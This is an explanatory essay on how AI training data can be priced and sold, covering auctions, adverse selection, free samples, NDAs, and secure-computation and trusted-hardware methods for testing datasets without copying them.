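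In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the item is worth to them do best by bidding that amount, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. The seller then learns what each bidder would pay without knowing what data the bidder already holds. The seller could also use the bids to estimate how many buyers would accept each posted price, although bids for an exclusive licence include the value of keeping the data from rivals.

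Bidders who are unsure what a dataset is worth to them can only bid their best guess. Suppose a dataset is worth $10 million to a developer if it fills a gap in its holdings and nothing otherwise. Five developers who don't compete with one another each see a 30% chance that they have the gap, so they all bid $3 million. The seller gets $3 million and learns nothing about who needs the data, and the winner has only a 30% chance of being able to use it. If the developers could find out before bidding, the data would have an 83% chance of going to one that could use it, because that is the chance that at least one of the five has the gap.

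Better-informed bidders can raise or lower the seller's revenue, depending on how many there are. With five informed bidders and no minimum price, at least two need the data 47% of the time, and their bidding raises the price to $10 million. The seller earns $4.7 million on average, more than the $3 million it gets when bidders have to guess whether they need the data. With only two informed bidders, both need the data 9% of the time, so the average falls to $0.9 million. A seller with few potential buyers might therefore prefer to keep them guessing, unless it can set a high minimum price.

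Part of a dataset's value may also be the same for every buyer, such as the part that depends on how many of its records are accurate. Suppose a dataset is worth $10 million to each of five bidders, who estimate its value at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million. The estimates are right on average, but if everyone bids its own estimate, the highest bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid of $12 million and loses $2 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. Careful bidders therefore bid less than their estimates, and they need to reduce their bids further when there are more bidders.

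In an open auction with a rising price, bidders can learn from seeing others drop out. With many goods, an early exit suggests that the bidder doubts the quality. With data, it could equally mean that the bidder already has something similar, which is no evidence of what the dataset is worth to anyone else.

A company that buys thousands of ad placements can measure how many sales they bring and adjust its bids, but a developer licensing an archive may get only one chance to decide what to offer.

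The seller can instead sell an option, where the buyer pays a fee now for the right to license the data at a fixed price later, after learning more about its value. For the developer with a 30% chance of a $10 million gain, an option to buy at $5 million is worth up to $1.5 million. Bergemann and Bonatti describe research on a seller that controls both a product and the information about it. With one buyer, the seller does best by revealing everything and offering a menu of such options, in which a lower final price costs more up front. Buyers who already expect the product to suit them choose the larger upfront fee. With several buyers, a two-stage auction has a similar effect. For training data, both arrangements work only if buyers can learn what the data is worth without being able to keep it.

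## Why is it hard to let a buyer inspect data before paying?

Letting a buyer inspect information before paying creates a problem known as the disclosure paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer doesn't know the value of information until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Arrow added that the paradox would disappear if the seller could control how the buyer used the information after seeing it. But the law provides only part of that control. Using information productively reveals some of it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. An owner who keeps the information secret may not be able to use it as well as others could. A newspaper, for example, would struggle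 to earn much from its archive by training its own language model.

In some ways a dataset is easier to sell than an idea, because an owner can advertise 2,000 hours of annotated surgery video without giving any of it away, whereas describing an idea often gives away all of it. But a buyer can learn little from the description about how much the video would improve a particular model. A company that receives the dataset has a perfect copy that is ready to use, while an idea usually still has to be developed, perhaps with the inventor's help. Deleting the files after training doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Meta, for instance, first downloaded LibGen as a test and later trained on it without a license.

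### Paying for the average

Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't judge a particular piece of information might pay based on the average value of information of that kind. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how this can drive away sellers of the best goods, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose three kinds of archive are equally common and a buyer can't tell them apart.

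| Archive | Worth to the buyer | Least its owner would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | $10 million | $8 million |
| Fair | $6 million | $5 million |
| Poor | $2 million | $1 million |

With full information, all three would sell. Without it, the buyer will pay no more than their average value of $6 million, so the owner of the good archive refuses. The buyer will then pay no more than $4 million, the average of the other two, so the owner of the fair archive refuses as well. Only the poor archive sells, and $3 million of the possible $4 million gain from trade is lost.

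In Akerlof's own, more extreme example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does. At any price *p* up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to buyers, so no cars sell at any price.

Adverse selection may be weaker with data because the seller keeps a copy. The owner of the good archive may be happy to accept $6 million for a non-exclusive licence. The danger is greater in exclusive sales and before the data exists. Akerlof points out that good quality raises the average for the whole group of sellers, so the reward goes mainly to the group. If buyers pay the average value of datasets from 100 labelling firms, a firm that spends $3 million to make its dataset worth $5 million more raises the price by only $50,000.

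The argument also requires the seller to know more than the buyer. A seller knows how carefully it checked its labels, but it usually doesn't know how much those labels would improve the buyer's model. Akerlof shows that trade can continue when both sides are equally uncertain. Buyers will sometimes pay for data they can't use, but owners of good data have no special reason to leave the market.

### Scores and guarantees from the seller

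A seller can train a model on its data and publish how much the model improved without revealing any records. However, the seller chooses the model, the test and the data used for comparison, and can report the best of several attempts. The score may also be inflated because some records resemble the test questions. Even if the seller reports the score honestly, it measures how much the data improves the seller's model, and the buyer's model may improve by a very different amount.

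The seller could back the score by agreeing to be paid only if the buyer's model improves. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, discuss such contracts for inventions. They find that payments are small when many sellers offer nothing of value and the seller has little money to put at risk. In a related model, sellers disclose part of what they know as evidence of the rest. Sellers earn more if they can risk more of their own money, and those with none have to disclose everything and earn nothing.

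The buyer usually trains the model and measures the result, so it could understate the improvement to avoid paying. The seller would need access to the buyer's tests to check the reported result.

### What a free sample costs

Chen, Li and Xu (2022), in *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, model a sale in which neither side knows how good the data is for the buyer's model. The seller gives away part of the dataset, the buyer trains on it, and both see the resulting accuracy. They update their beliefs about the whole dataset, and the seller then sets a price for the remainder. Chen and colleagues call this costly signalling, because the buyer can keep the sample and won't pay for it later. The most the buyer will pay for the remainder is:

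expected value of a model trained on all the data − value of the model trained on the sample

Suppose a buyer with no other data values each percentage point of accuracy at $100,000. A model trained on the full dataset would be 80% accurate if the data is good and 40% accurate if it is poor, and the two are equally likely. A model trained on a sample would be 30% accurate if the data is good and 10% accurate if it is poor, so the buyer can tell from the sample which it is.

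| Seller's approach | Price if the data is good | Price if it is poor | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sample | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Sample first | $5 million | $3 million | $4 million |

Good results raise the price and bad results lower it by the same amount on average, but the seller still loses the $2 million the sample is worth. Chen and colleagues prove that sharing nothing is best whenever the buyer's valuation is a function of accuracy multiplied by a function of the buyer's private circumstances, as when each buyer has its own fixed price per point of accuracy.

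A sample can raise the seller's revenue when buyers differ in how much they gain from better data and have little use for an inaccurate model. Suppose the data is equally likely to be good or poor. Half of buyers would gain $12 million from good data and $2 million from poor data, while the other half would gain $2 million from either. Without a sample, the seller does best by charging $7 million, which only the first group will pay, and earns an average of $3.5 million per buyer. If a sample with no value of its own reveals the quality, the seller can charge $12 million for good data, which only the first group will pay, and $2 million for poor data, which both groups will pay. The seller then earns $6 million per buyer when the data is good and $2 million when it is poor, for an average of $4 million.

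### What a sample can miss

The sample must also represent the whole dataset. A seller may choose its best records, so a buyer should insist on a random selection or pick the records itself.

Even a random sample can hide duplication. If a dataset of a million records consists of 100,000 different records, each appearing ten times, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only four or five matching pairs on average. The buyer would see almost no duplication in a dataset that is 90% redundant. A sample may also contain too few rare records to show their value, and a short training run on it won't show how well a model would perform after a long run on the full dataset.

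Chen and colleagues get their clearest results by assuming that every record contributes equally. When records or groups of records differ, the seller must choose which ones to give away as well as how many. Chen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even about 73% of the best possible revenue. Selling everything without a sample guarantees at least 1/*k* of that revenue, where *k* is the number of buyer types.

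A developer could also get as much text as one full archive contains, without paying, by collecting a 5% sample from each of 20 owners of similar archives.

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models sellers competing for a buyer that wants to estimate a number from noisy measurements. Each seller commits to a number of free measurements before learning how noisy its data will be for that buyer. The buyer judges the noise from how widely the free measurements vary, then buys from the seller with the best combination of apparent quality and cost.

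A seller that offers samples takes two risks. If its data is noisy, the samples make it less likely to win the sale. If its data is good, it may win but sell less, because the buyer needs fewer measurements when they are accurate. At the same cost, a buyer that believes the typical error is half as large will buy half as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, there are settings with an equilibrium in which nobody offers samples. But in any given setting, once there are enough sellers, they all offer the maximum, because a seller that offered less would probably lose to a rival that looked better. Simulations also produced equilibria between these extremes.

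These results assume that sellers can't choose which measurements to show and that buyers can use the free measurements only for evaluation. The second assumption removes the central cost in Chen and colleagues' model, and is reasonable if a contract or a controlled computer system can enforce it.

### Reputation

A seller's past sales are evidence of whether its descriptions are honest, though they don't show what is in a new dataset. Reputation works best when the two sides trade often. A developer can order a small batch of labels, check them, and order more only if they are good. A publisher that expects to license its archive to a developer only once has less to lose by exaggerating.

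A good reputation also can't show that a dataset will be useful. The data may be as accurate as the seller says, but the buyer may already have the same text. Buyers have reputations too. If a developer trained on data supplied only for evaluation, other owners might refuse to deal with it, but only if they found out.

### Confidentiality agreements and the law

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets a buyer inspect data after promising to use it only for evaluation. *Do NDAs Help to Sell Ideas?*, a study of 900 agreements on an online marketplace for digital start-ups, found that sellers who required an NDA were 24% more likely to share profit figures, which suggests that NDAs encourage disclosure. But profit figures help a buyer assess a start-up without handing over the business, whereas a dataset's records are the product itself.

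Buyers may also refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement. Sellers often waive confidentiality rights to get more buyers to take part, according to *Attracting skeptical buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008). An agreement gives the seller grounds to sue, and a buyer may not think material of doubtful value is worth that risk. AI developers have another reason for caution, because their web crawls may already contain some of the same text. A developer that signed, inspected the archive and trained on its existing copy might have to prove where that copy came from.

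The seller's main problem is that it may never find out that a developer kept a copy of the data, because a model's weights don't list the documents used in training. Even a developer that deletes the data keeps what it learned from the trial. If a certain kind of worked solution greatly improved its model, for example, it can commission similar solutions from somebody else.

Copyright and trade-secret law have similar limits. Copyright protects how an author expresses facts but not the facts themselves, and how far it restricts AI training is still unsettled in the United States. Trade-secret law protects only information its owner has kept secret, so it can cover unpublished records but not articles on a public website. Under either law, the owner usually has to discover the misuse and pay for a lawsuit.

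### Disclosing first and still being paid

Anton and Yao (1994) argued in *Expropriation and inventions* that an inventor with no legal protection may still be able to get paid. In their model, the inventor shows the invention to one of two competing firms for free. That firm then knows what the invention is worth and can use it without paying. But the inventor can also reveal it to the other firm, which gives the first firm a reason to pay.

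Suppose an invention earns a firm $20 million if it is the only user, but earns two firms $7 million each if both use it. The inventor shows it to firm A. If A offers nothing, the inventor can go to firm B, which would gain $7 million from using it. A should therefore offer about $7 million to keep B from getting it, which still leaves A with about $13 million. The payment has to depend on A remaining the only user, because otherwise the inventor could take the money and then go to B.

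The threat works because the inventor would profit from carrying it out. Anton and Yao explain that a cheated inventor might tell B out of spite, but A can't count on that. If A's offer is well below $7 million, however, B and the inventor can agree on a contract that benefits both. Its terms also deter inventors with worthless ideas, so B doesn't have to inspect the invention first.

Some of this carries over to datasets. The owner still has the data after giving A a copy, so it can supply B at almost no cost. But A will pay the owner enough not to supply B only if exclusivity is worth more to A than the data is worth to B. In the invention example, A would lose $13 million if B got the invention, and B would gain only $7 million. In the earlier example of a buyer with one rival, however, having the dataset alone was worth only $6 million more to the buyer than sharing it, while a rival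 with the same figures would pay up to $12 million for a copy. The owner would therefore earn more by selling to the rival than by accepting the buyer's money not to.

The contracts also depend on profits that a court could verify. An invention may lead to a separate product with its own sales, but nobody can easily identify the profit from one dataset among the thousands used to train a language model. The parties could instead make payment conditional on rivals not training on the data. But A would then have to find out what was in its rivals' training sets, which companies normally keep secret.

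The threat is weaker still if the rival has similar data or the buyer has no competitor that could use the data. Disclosing before payment is therefore most plausible for a specialised dataset in a market with two main firms, such as data that predicts the price of one commodity. The owner of a general news archive would take a much larger risk.

An owner could also threaten to publish the data. *Intellectual Property Disclosure as “Threat”* models firms that enforce agreements with one another by threatening to disclose knowledge that could bring several new competitors into a market. But publishing an archive would end the owner's chances of selling it.

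In Anton and Yao's 2005 model, if the law protects only part of what an owner has, the owner does better to sell that part first. The seller can then stake the proceeds as a guarantee of the unprotected part, and so has to disclose less of it. For instance, a news publisher might license its copyrighted articles before offering records of which ones people read to the end.

### Letting a marketplace do the testing

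An intermediary can examine the data without giving it to the buyer. Akerlof describes merchants who can recognise and guarantee quality, and who earn up to the difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. Anton and Yao note that an intermediary such as a venture capitalist has less incentive to steal an idea than a company that could use it directly. Castro Fernandez and colleagues propose a marketplace in which an arbiter combines datasets from several sellers, and a buyer can offer to pay only if its classifier reaches a certain accuracy.

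In *Try Before You Buy*, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020) turned this idea into a purchasing procedure. They had surveyed more than 75 data marketplaces, and in almost all of them buyers had to decide from a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. In their procedure, the marketplace runs the buyer's algorithm on the sellers' data and reports only the accuracy. The buyer works out how much money that accuracy is worth and chooses one dataset at a time.

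The procedure has two versions, both of which avoid testing every combination of datasets (65,536 of them if there are 16 datasets):

- **Stand-alone:** The marketplace tests each dataset once by itself, which takes 16 tests. The buyer takes the remaining dataset with the highest value minus price, and estimates how much it would add from how much the last purchase added.
- **Assisted:** After each purchase, the marketplace tests every remaining dataset together with those already bought. This takes at most 136 tests for 16 datasets.

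The buyer stops when the next dataset would add too little value to justify its price. It can also set a tolerance for losses, in case a dataset becomes useful after later purchases. A tolerance of 10% lets it overpay by up to a tenth of the value it could still gain.

In simulations where each extra dataset added the same amount or less than the one before, the assisted version earned the buyer as much profit as knowing every combination's accuracy in advance. The stand-alone version earned over 90% as much. Rules that ignored the test results earned less than half as much and sometimes lost money. Both versions did worse when datasets were worth more together than separately, but they still beat those rules.

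The researchers then used records of 11.1 million Chicago taxi rides from 2019. They treated the 15 largest taxi companies as sellers, and the smaller ones combined as a sixteenth, and used the data to forecast hourly demand in the Jefferson Park district. Both versions earned more than 90% of the maximum profit when prices were unrelated to value. A company's size was a poor guide to the value of its data, partly because large companies worked mostly in other parts of the city.

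This is encouraging evidence that buyers can choose among datasets with a few tests, but it doesn't show that the data would stay secret. The taxi records were already public, and the researchers simulated the prices and assumed that the data's value to the buyer equalled the accuracy the buyer achieved with it. To keep data secret, a marketplace would need a sandbox, an isolated system where buyers could run algorithms without extracting the records. Some marketplaces, including Otonomo and Battlefin, already offered something similar in 2020.

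Both sides also have to trust the marketplace. It holds the sellers' data and the buyer's algorithm, and it would also need the buyer's existing data to measure how much a new dataset adds. A marketplace that earns commission has a reason to report good results. The procedure is much easier for a taxi forecast than for a language model, where each of the 136 tests could be an expensive training run. The stand-alone version could also miss two datasets that are valuable only together.

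Later research has tried to remove the need for a trusted marketplace. The protocol from Peng and colleagues lets a buyer and seller jointly compute how useful a dataset is while keeping their data hidden from each other. They consider running this test before or after the seller sets a price, and the order can affect how much the seller earns. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $2 million to a buyer. A seller that sees the result first can charge the dataset's full value, earning an average of $6 million. A seller that has to set a price before the test does best by charging $10 million, but the buyer then refuses half the time, so the seller averages $5 million.

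### Does the seller have the right to sell?

A pirated book is as useful for training as a licensed copy, so testing a model's accuracy can't show who owns its training data. The buyer must examine contracts as well as the data, and the seller may not hold the necessary rights, as Meta found with book publishers. A newspaper may own its staff's articles but not its freelancers' work or agency photographs, and a hospital may hold patient records without permission to sell them for AI training. *A Survey on Data Markets* lists data ownership as an unresolved challenge in the field.

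Sellers can promise that they have the necessary rights and agree to cover the buyer's losses if they don't. This indemnity covers only as much as the seller can pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another owner will bring a successful claim for $30 million. Without an indemnity, the buyer's expected cost is $3 million, so the buyer will pay $3 million less for the data. If the seller could pay at most $10 million, the indemnity reduces the buyer's expected cost by $1 million, to $2 million.

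A buyer may also lose a model it has trained on disputed data. It can return or delete the files, but it can't easily remove their effect from the model's weights. It may have to train a replacement, as the Norwegian researchers did, which could cost a commercial developer far more than the original licence.

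## Can a buyer test data without being able to copy it?

A buyer can test data without being able to copy it if the dataset is small and the model is simple. Two technologies can run a test on the seller's data and show the buyer only the result. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) relies on cryptography, and trusted execution environments (TEEs) rely on specially designed processors. They differ greatly in speed and in whom the buyer and seller have to trust.

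### Computing with hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Many versions split each number into random pieces. Suppose a seller has the number 7, a buyer has 5, and they want the total. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum.

1. The seller keeps a random number, 52, and sends the buyer 55. The pieces add up to 107, which becomes 7, but the buyer learns nothing from the 55 alone.
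2. The buyer keeps 81 and sends the seller 24. These add up to 105, which becomes 5.
3. Each party adds the pieces it holds. The seller gets 76, and the buyer gets 136, which becomes 36.
4. They reveal these two totals, which add up to 112, so the answer is 12.

Multiplying hidden numbers takes extra messages, and comparing them takes many more. Testing a model can require millions of these steps. MPC also can't hide what follows from the answer. In this example, the buyer can subtract its own 5 from 12 to get the seller's number.

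The faster protocols rely on everyone following the instructions. Stricter ones, which cryptographers call maliciously secure, detect when a party alters its pieces. In one common design, the parties also hold pieces of a check number, equal to the hidden number multiplied by a secret key that neither party knows. To avoid detection, a seller that adds 3 to its piece would also have to add 3 times the key to the check number, which it can't do without the key.

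### Sealing the data inside a processor

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as an isolated environment within a computer. The TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, which protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. The processor can also prove which program it is running, in a process called attestation. A seller can therefore read the test program and check the proof that the processor is running it before sending any data.

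TEEs are fast because the processor works on ordinary, decrypted numbers. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which TEEs slowed language models on Nvidia's Hopper processors by no more than 7%. By contrast, *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a network with only four layers took over 3.5 hours with one of the best of the less demanding MPC protocols.

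| | MPC | TEE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the parties must trust | Nobody else, a majority of the participants, or an outside helper, depending on the protocol | The processor's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| What could expose the data | Participants combining their pieces, or a programming error | An attack on the hardware, or a programming error |
| Cost | Slow, with very heavy communication | Close to ordinary speed, on suitable hardware |

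Researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by timing their operations and observing which parts of memory they use. Wang and colleagues also object that the hardware is expensive, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer it through their cloud services.

### A joint test with a hash check

Peng and colleagues use MPC for their joint test of a dataset's usefulness. To guard against a seller that tests one version of its data and delivers another, they also use a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and with a good hash nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code.

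1. The buyer and seller agree on a measure of usefulness, such as accuracy on the buyer's test cases.
2. The seller publishes a hash of its dataset on a well-known website or a blockchain.
3. The seller splits its dataset into random pieces, and the buyer does the same with its test cases.
4. Together they compute the hash of the hidden dataset. If it doesn't match the published one, they stop.
5. They compute the usefulness score with a maliciously secure protocol, which detects tampering.
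6. They reveal the score to the buyer, the seller or both. Everything else stays hidden.

If the buyer goes ahead, it can hash the delivered files and compare the result with the published hash. A match proves that the seller delivered the dataset it had committed to, though not that the records are true or that the seller owns them.

Hashing a file normally takes a moment, but hashing hidden data is slow. Hashing 128 kilobytes took 529 seconds with the standard SHA-256 method and 62 seconds with LowMC, a cipher designed for MPC. The time grows in proportion to the data, so a gigabyte would take about 50 days with SHA-256 and about six days with LowMC.

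The protocol therefore has a faster option, in which the seller divides the dataset into blocks and the buyer checks a random selection. The chance of catching a seller that has falsified some of the blocks is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of blocks falsified)^(number of blocks checked)

If the seller has falsified 1% of the dataset's blocks, checking a sample of 458 gives a 99% chance of detection and takes less than a minute, however large the dataset is. If the seller has falsified only 0.1%, the chance falls to 37%. Peng and colleagues argue that such small changes would rarely raise the score much, because the seller doesn't know the buyer's test cases. The buyer can hash all the delivered files after the sale, so sampling creates no doubt about them.

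The table shows running times in minutes for records with ten fields each. If 5% of the blocks were falsified, the sampled check had a 95% chance of detecting it. The first task measures the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The second counts how many people appear on both the buyer's and the seller's lists. A camera shop could use it to learn how many of its customers are on a social network's list of photography fans.

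| Records | Classifier, full hash | Classifier, sampled | Matching lists, full hash | Matching lists, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| 65,536 | 208 | 0.06 | 44 | 2.4 |

Peng and colleagues also tested decision trees on breast cancer records, which took 9 to 29 seconds, and a small neural network on images of handwritten digits, which took about 97 seconds.

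The times for these classifiers exclude training, which happens before the joint test. Training separately also leaves a security gap. If the seller trains the model alone, a hash of the dataset doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the problem because it has no separate training stage and compares each new case with the stored records. Using one to calculate Shapley values for three sellers with 65,536 records between them took about 3.4 hours.

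The experiments simulated three sellers and one buyer on a fast local network, using a protocol that is secure only if a majority of the four are honest. A sale between one buyer and one seller can't rely on an honest majority, so these times don't apply to it. The protocol also assumes that the buyer supplies genuine test cases. A dishonest buyer could supply misleading ones to lower the score and then the price, a problem Peng and colleagues leave for future work.

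LowMC may not be safe enough for this purpose either. Wang and colleagues reject it because its hashes are so short that a seller might find two datasets with the same hash.

### Testing data against the buyer's own model

A score based only on the seller's data can mislead a buyer who already has similar data. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) scores the new data using the buyer's existing model, which reflects the data it has already learned from, without training it further. The score depends on how badly the model predicts the new data, how uncertain its predictions are and how varied the data is, on the theory that a model learns most from varied examples that are difficult for it.

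The seller first picks a small subset to represent the dataset, and the buyer checks a random sample of the other records to confirm that they resemble it. The two then run the buyer's model on the subset. They compute the first layers together with MPC, the seller runs the middle layers on its own computer, and the buyer runs the last ones. Each proves to the other that a random sample of its calculations was correct. A final MPC step produces the score.

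This saves time but gives up some secrecy. The seller sees the weights of the middle layers, and the buyer sees what those layers output for each record in the subset. For images, Wong and colleagues accept this only if the pictures an attacker could reconstruct from the outputs would be unrecognisable to a person. This practical test doesn't prove that the images are protected, because a model might still learn something from an image that a person can't recognise.

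The protocol was tested on three standard collections of small images, with 1,000 images for sale and a subset of 50 each time. Each buyer's model was first replaced with a smaller imitation.

| Image collection | Parameters in the smaller model | Time after preparation | Total time | Data exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3,968 | 45 seconds | 13 minutes | 436 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 83,126 | 66 seconds | 13 minutes | 381 GB |
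| CIFAR-100 | 1,727,588 | 15 minutes | 56 minutes | 1,586 GB |

In the last test, the two parties exchanged about 1.6 terabytes to evaluate roughly three megabytes of images. Both ran on the same computer, but over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer alone would take about three and a half hours.

When a simulated buyer used the scores to decide which batches of images to acquire first, its model improved faster than when it chose batches at random. On CIFAR-10, the scores worked about as well as an existing method that selects only for variety. The scores rank datasets but don't estimate how much accuracy each would add, so a buyer can't convert them directly into a price. Mislabelled images can also score well, because a model predicts wrong labels badly. PrivaDE relies on an outside authority to certify that the data is authentic, and on another to approve how the buyer has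 divided its model.

SecDVA keeps all of the buyer's model secret. Without training the model, it estimates how the seller's data would change the weights and compares this with the change that would most help the buyer's task. In tests without encryption, its estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.97 with a separate measure of the data's value. With MPC, assessing one batch on a large model took about two hours. In batches of 32, the size used in the unencrypted tests, 10,000 examples would take about 26 days if the batches ran one after another.

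SecDVA also needs a third party to supply random numbers before the test. The marketplace can do this without seeing any data, as long as it doesn't collude with either side. In *ZK-Value* (2026), the marketplace also calculates the scores and publishes a proof that they match the datasets the parties committed to. Such a proof would stop it from inflating scores to earn more commission.

### Bargaining inside protected hardware

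A buyer that can see only scores has to think of the right tests in advance. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, assumes it is a forklift and receives an elephant. Similarly, a dataset could pass every accuracy test and still be full of private phone numbers.

One proposal is to let software examine the whole secret. The seller and buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller's agent reveals the secret, and the two agents negotiate a price. If both accept, the TEE releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, the TEE deletes the secret and the record of the negotiation.

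Stephenson and colleagues model the sale of an invention, not a dataset. An invention worth ω to the buyer would earn the seller α₀ω without a deal, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. This α₀ stands for the seller's outside option and has nothing to do with the earlier uses of α. If the agents divide the gain from trade equally, the seller's share of the invention's value is:

seller's share = α₀ + (1 − α₀)/2 = (1 + α₀)/2

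Suppose the invention is worth $10 million and the seller could earn $4 million without this buyer. The deal creates a gain of $6 million. If they split that gain equally, the seller gets $7 million and the buyer keeps $3 million.

Applying this to data takes some care. An owner that grants a non-exclusive licence can keep selling to others, so α₀ should include only the income it gives up by making the deal. The model also assumes that the buyer gets nothing if it refuses, but a developer may already have similar data. And an agent may be able to judge an invention from a description, but to judge a dataset it would usually have to train a model inside the TEE.

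A budget limits the damage when agents make mistakes. Suppose inventions are worth up to $10 million, the seller's share is 60%, and the buyer's agent makes random errors in its offers. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low and accepts those that are too high. Without a budget, the buyer stops gaining on average once errors reach $4 million in either direction; a budget of $6 million raises that threshold to $6 million.

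An agent may also fail to recognise that it is safe to share. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to act for the seller of an invention and scored their disclosure from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they were not in a TEE and 0.45 when told they were. When a simulated attestation confirmed this, the average rose only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less. When the attestation failed, all ten disclosed less and the average fell to 0.09. This is less of a problem for data sales, where an ordinary program could check the attestation and release the whole dataset to the test.

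### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

The companies that operate TEEs might be tempted to steal what is inside. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among several providers so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to recover it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty each would pay if caught. The conspirators escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and each then gains ω/*k*. Otherwise each loses *C*. The conspiracy doesn't pay if the secret is worth no more than:

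Φ = *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.1, the limit is 3 × 0.271 / 0.729, or about 1.1 times the penalty. The table gives the limit for other cases as a multiple of *C*.

| Providers needed to recover the secret | 1% chance of detection each | 10% chance of detection each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 3.5 |

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that real providers could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume that recovering it takes three providers, that each breach has a 0.5% chance of detection, and that a provider caught stealing loses $7.5 billion in future profits. They also assume that conspiracies are easier to detect than separate breaches. Without that assumption, the formula above gives about $340 million.

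For datasets the limit is probably lower still, because a test program that reads the whole dataset on one machine exposes it to a single provider. With *k* = 1 and the same figures, the limit is about $38 million. Keeping the data divided while training on it would bring back the overhead of MPC. The calculation also covers only one secret, so if a breach exposed several datasets at once, their combined value would have to stay below the limit. It doesn't apply to outside hackers, who have no cloud business to lose.

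### What changes when a buyer can forget

Schlegel and Sun study the same idea more generally. They imagine a pill that makes a person forget chosen information. Others can see the person take the pill, and the person remembers taking it. Software in a TEE can do something similar by deleting what it has learned and proving that it ran a program that does this.

One answer to the disclosure paradox is for the buyer to forget the information if it doesn't pay. The buyer gives the payment to an intermediary before inspecting the information. It then either keeps the information and lets the seller have the money, or takes the money back and forgets what it saw. In the model, the seller can safely reveal everything because a buyer that refuses to pay ends up knowing no more than before.

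The buyer could also require the seller to delete the data, which would prevent a second sale and make an exclusive licence more believable. This is much harder to arrange for a dataset, because the owner had the data long before the sale and can't easily prove that no other copy exists, whereas the buyer's only copy was inside the TEE from the start.

A seller can even earn more by forgetting what its customers bought. Suppose a customer can buy a product on each of two days and values it equally both times, with any value between $0 and $10 equally likely. A seller that remembers purchases charges $3 on the first day, then $6 on the second if the customer bought and $3 if not. Customers foresee this, so anyone who values the product at less than $6 waits. The seller earns an average of $4.50 per customer over the two days. A seller that forgets purchases charges $5 each day and earns an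 average of $5 per customer in total. A developer that buys yearly updates to a dataset has the same reason to hide how useful the first year's data was, and might test data more readily if the seller's system forgot the scores.

### What test results give away

Neither MPC nor a TEE protects information that the result reveals. In the matching-lists test, a camera shop could submit a list containing only one customer. A result of 1 would show that this person is on the social network's list. A minimum list size wouldn't prevent this, because the shop could submit 1,000 names, then resubmit them with one more and see whether the count went up.

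A model's score can leak information in the same way. A buyer could find out which books a collection contains by using the hidden-name questions from the Books3 study, one passage at a time. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) warns that valuation scores can expose sensitive information about individual records and a dataset's make-up.

A few test scores can't reveal a whole archive. An accuracy figure rounded to a tenth of a percentage point has 1,001 possible values, so it conveys at most about ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers. The risk is greater when a single fact is sensitive, as with medical records, or when a buyer can run thousands of tests.

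The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a test result that any one record can hardly affect it. But a buyer that repeats a test can average out the noise, so the seller also has to limit the total number of tests. More noise and fewer tests protect the seller better but give an honest buyer less information. Schlegel and Sun mention one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. In practice these need a trusted execution environment (TEE), and they could limit each buyer to one test only if the seller knew that two accounts didn't belong to the same company.

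The NDAI arrangement reveals less when a sale fails, because the buyer learns only that there was no deal. But the buyer can't learn much about its own needs from that and has to trust its agent's judgement.

### After the test

Even a perfectly secret test may be too small to predict the result of a full training run, as happened with the short trials on WikiText. Most of the MPC experiments used small models with images or tables. SecDVA also handled a large model, but it is designed for fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. A TEE could run a more realistic trial at close to normal speed. The buyer would still have to pay for the computing and send its model, and perhaps its own data, into the TEE.

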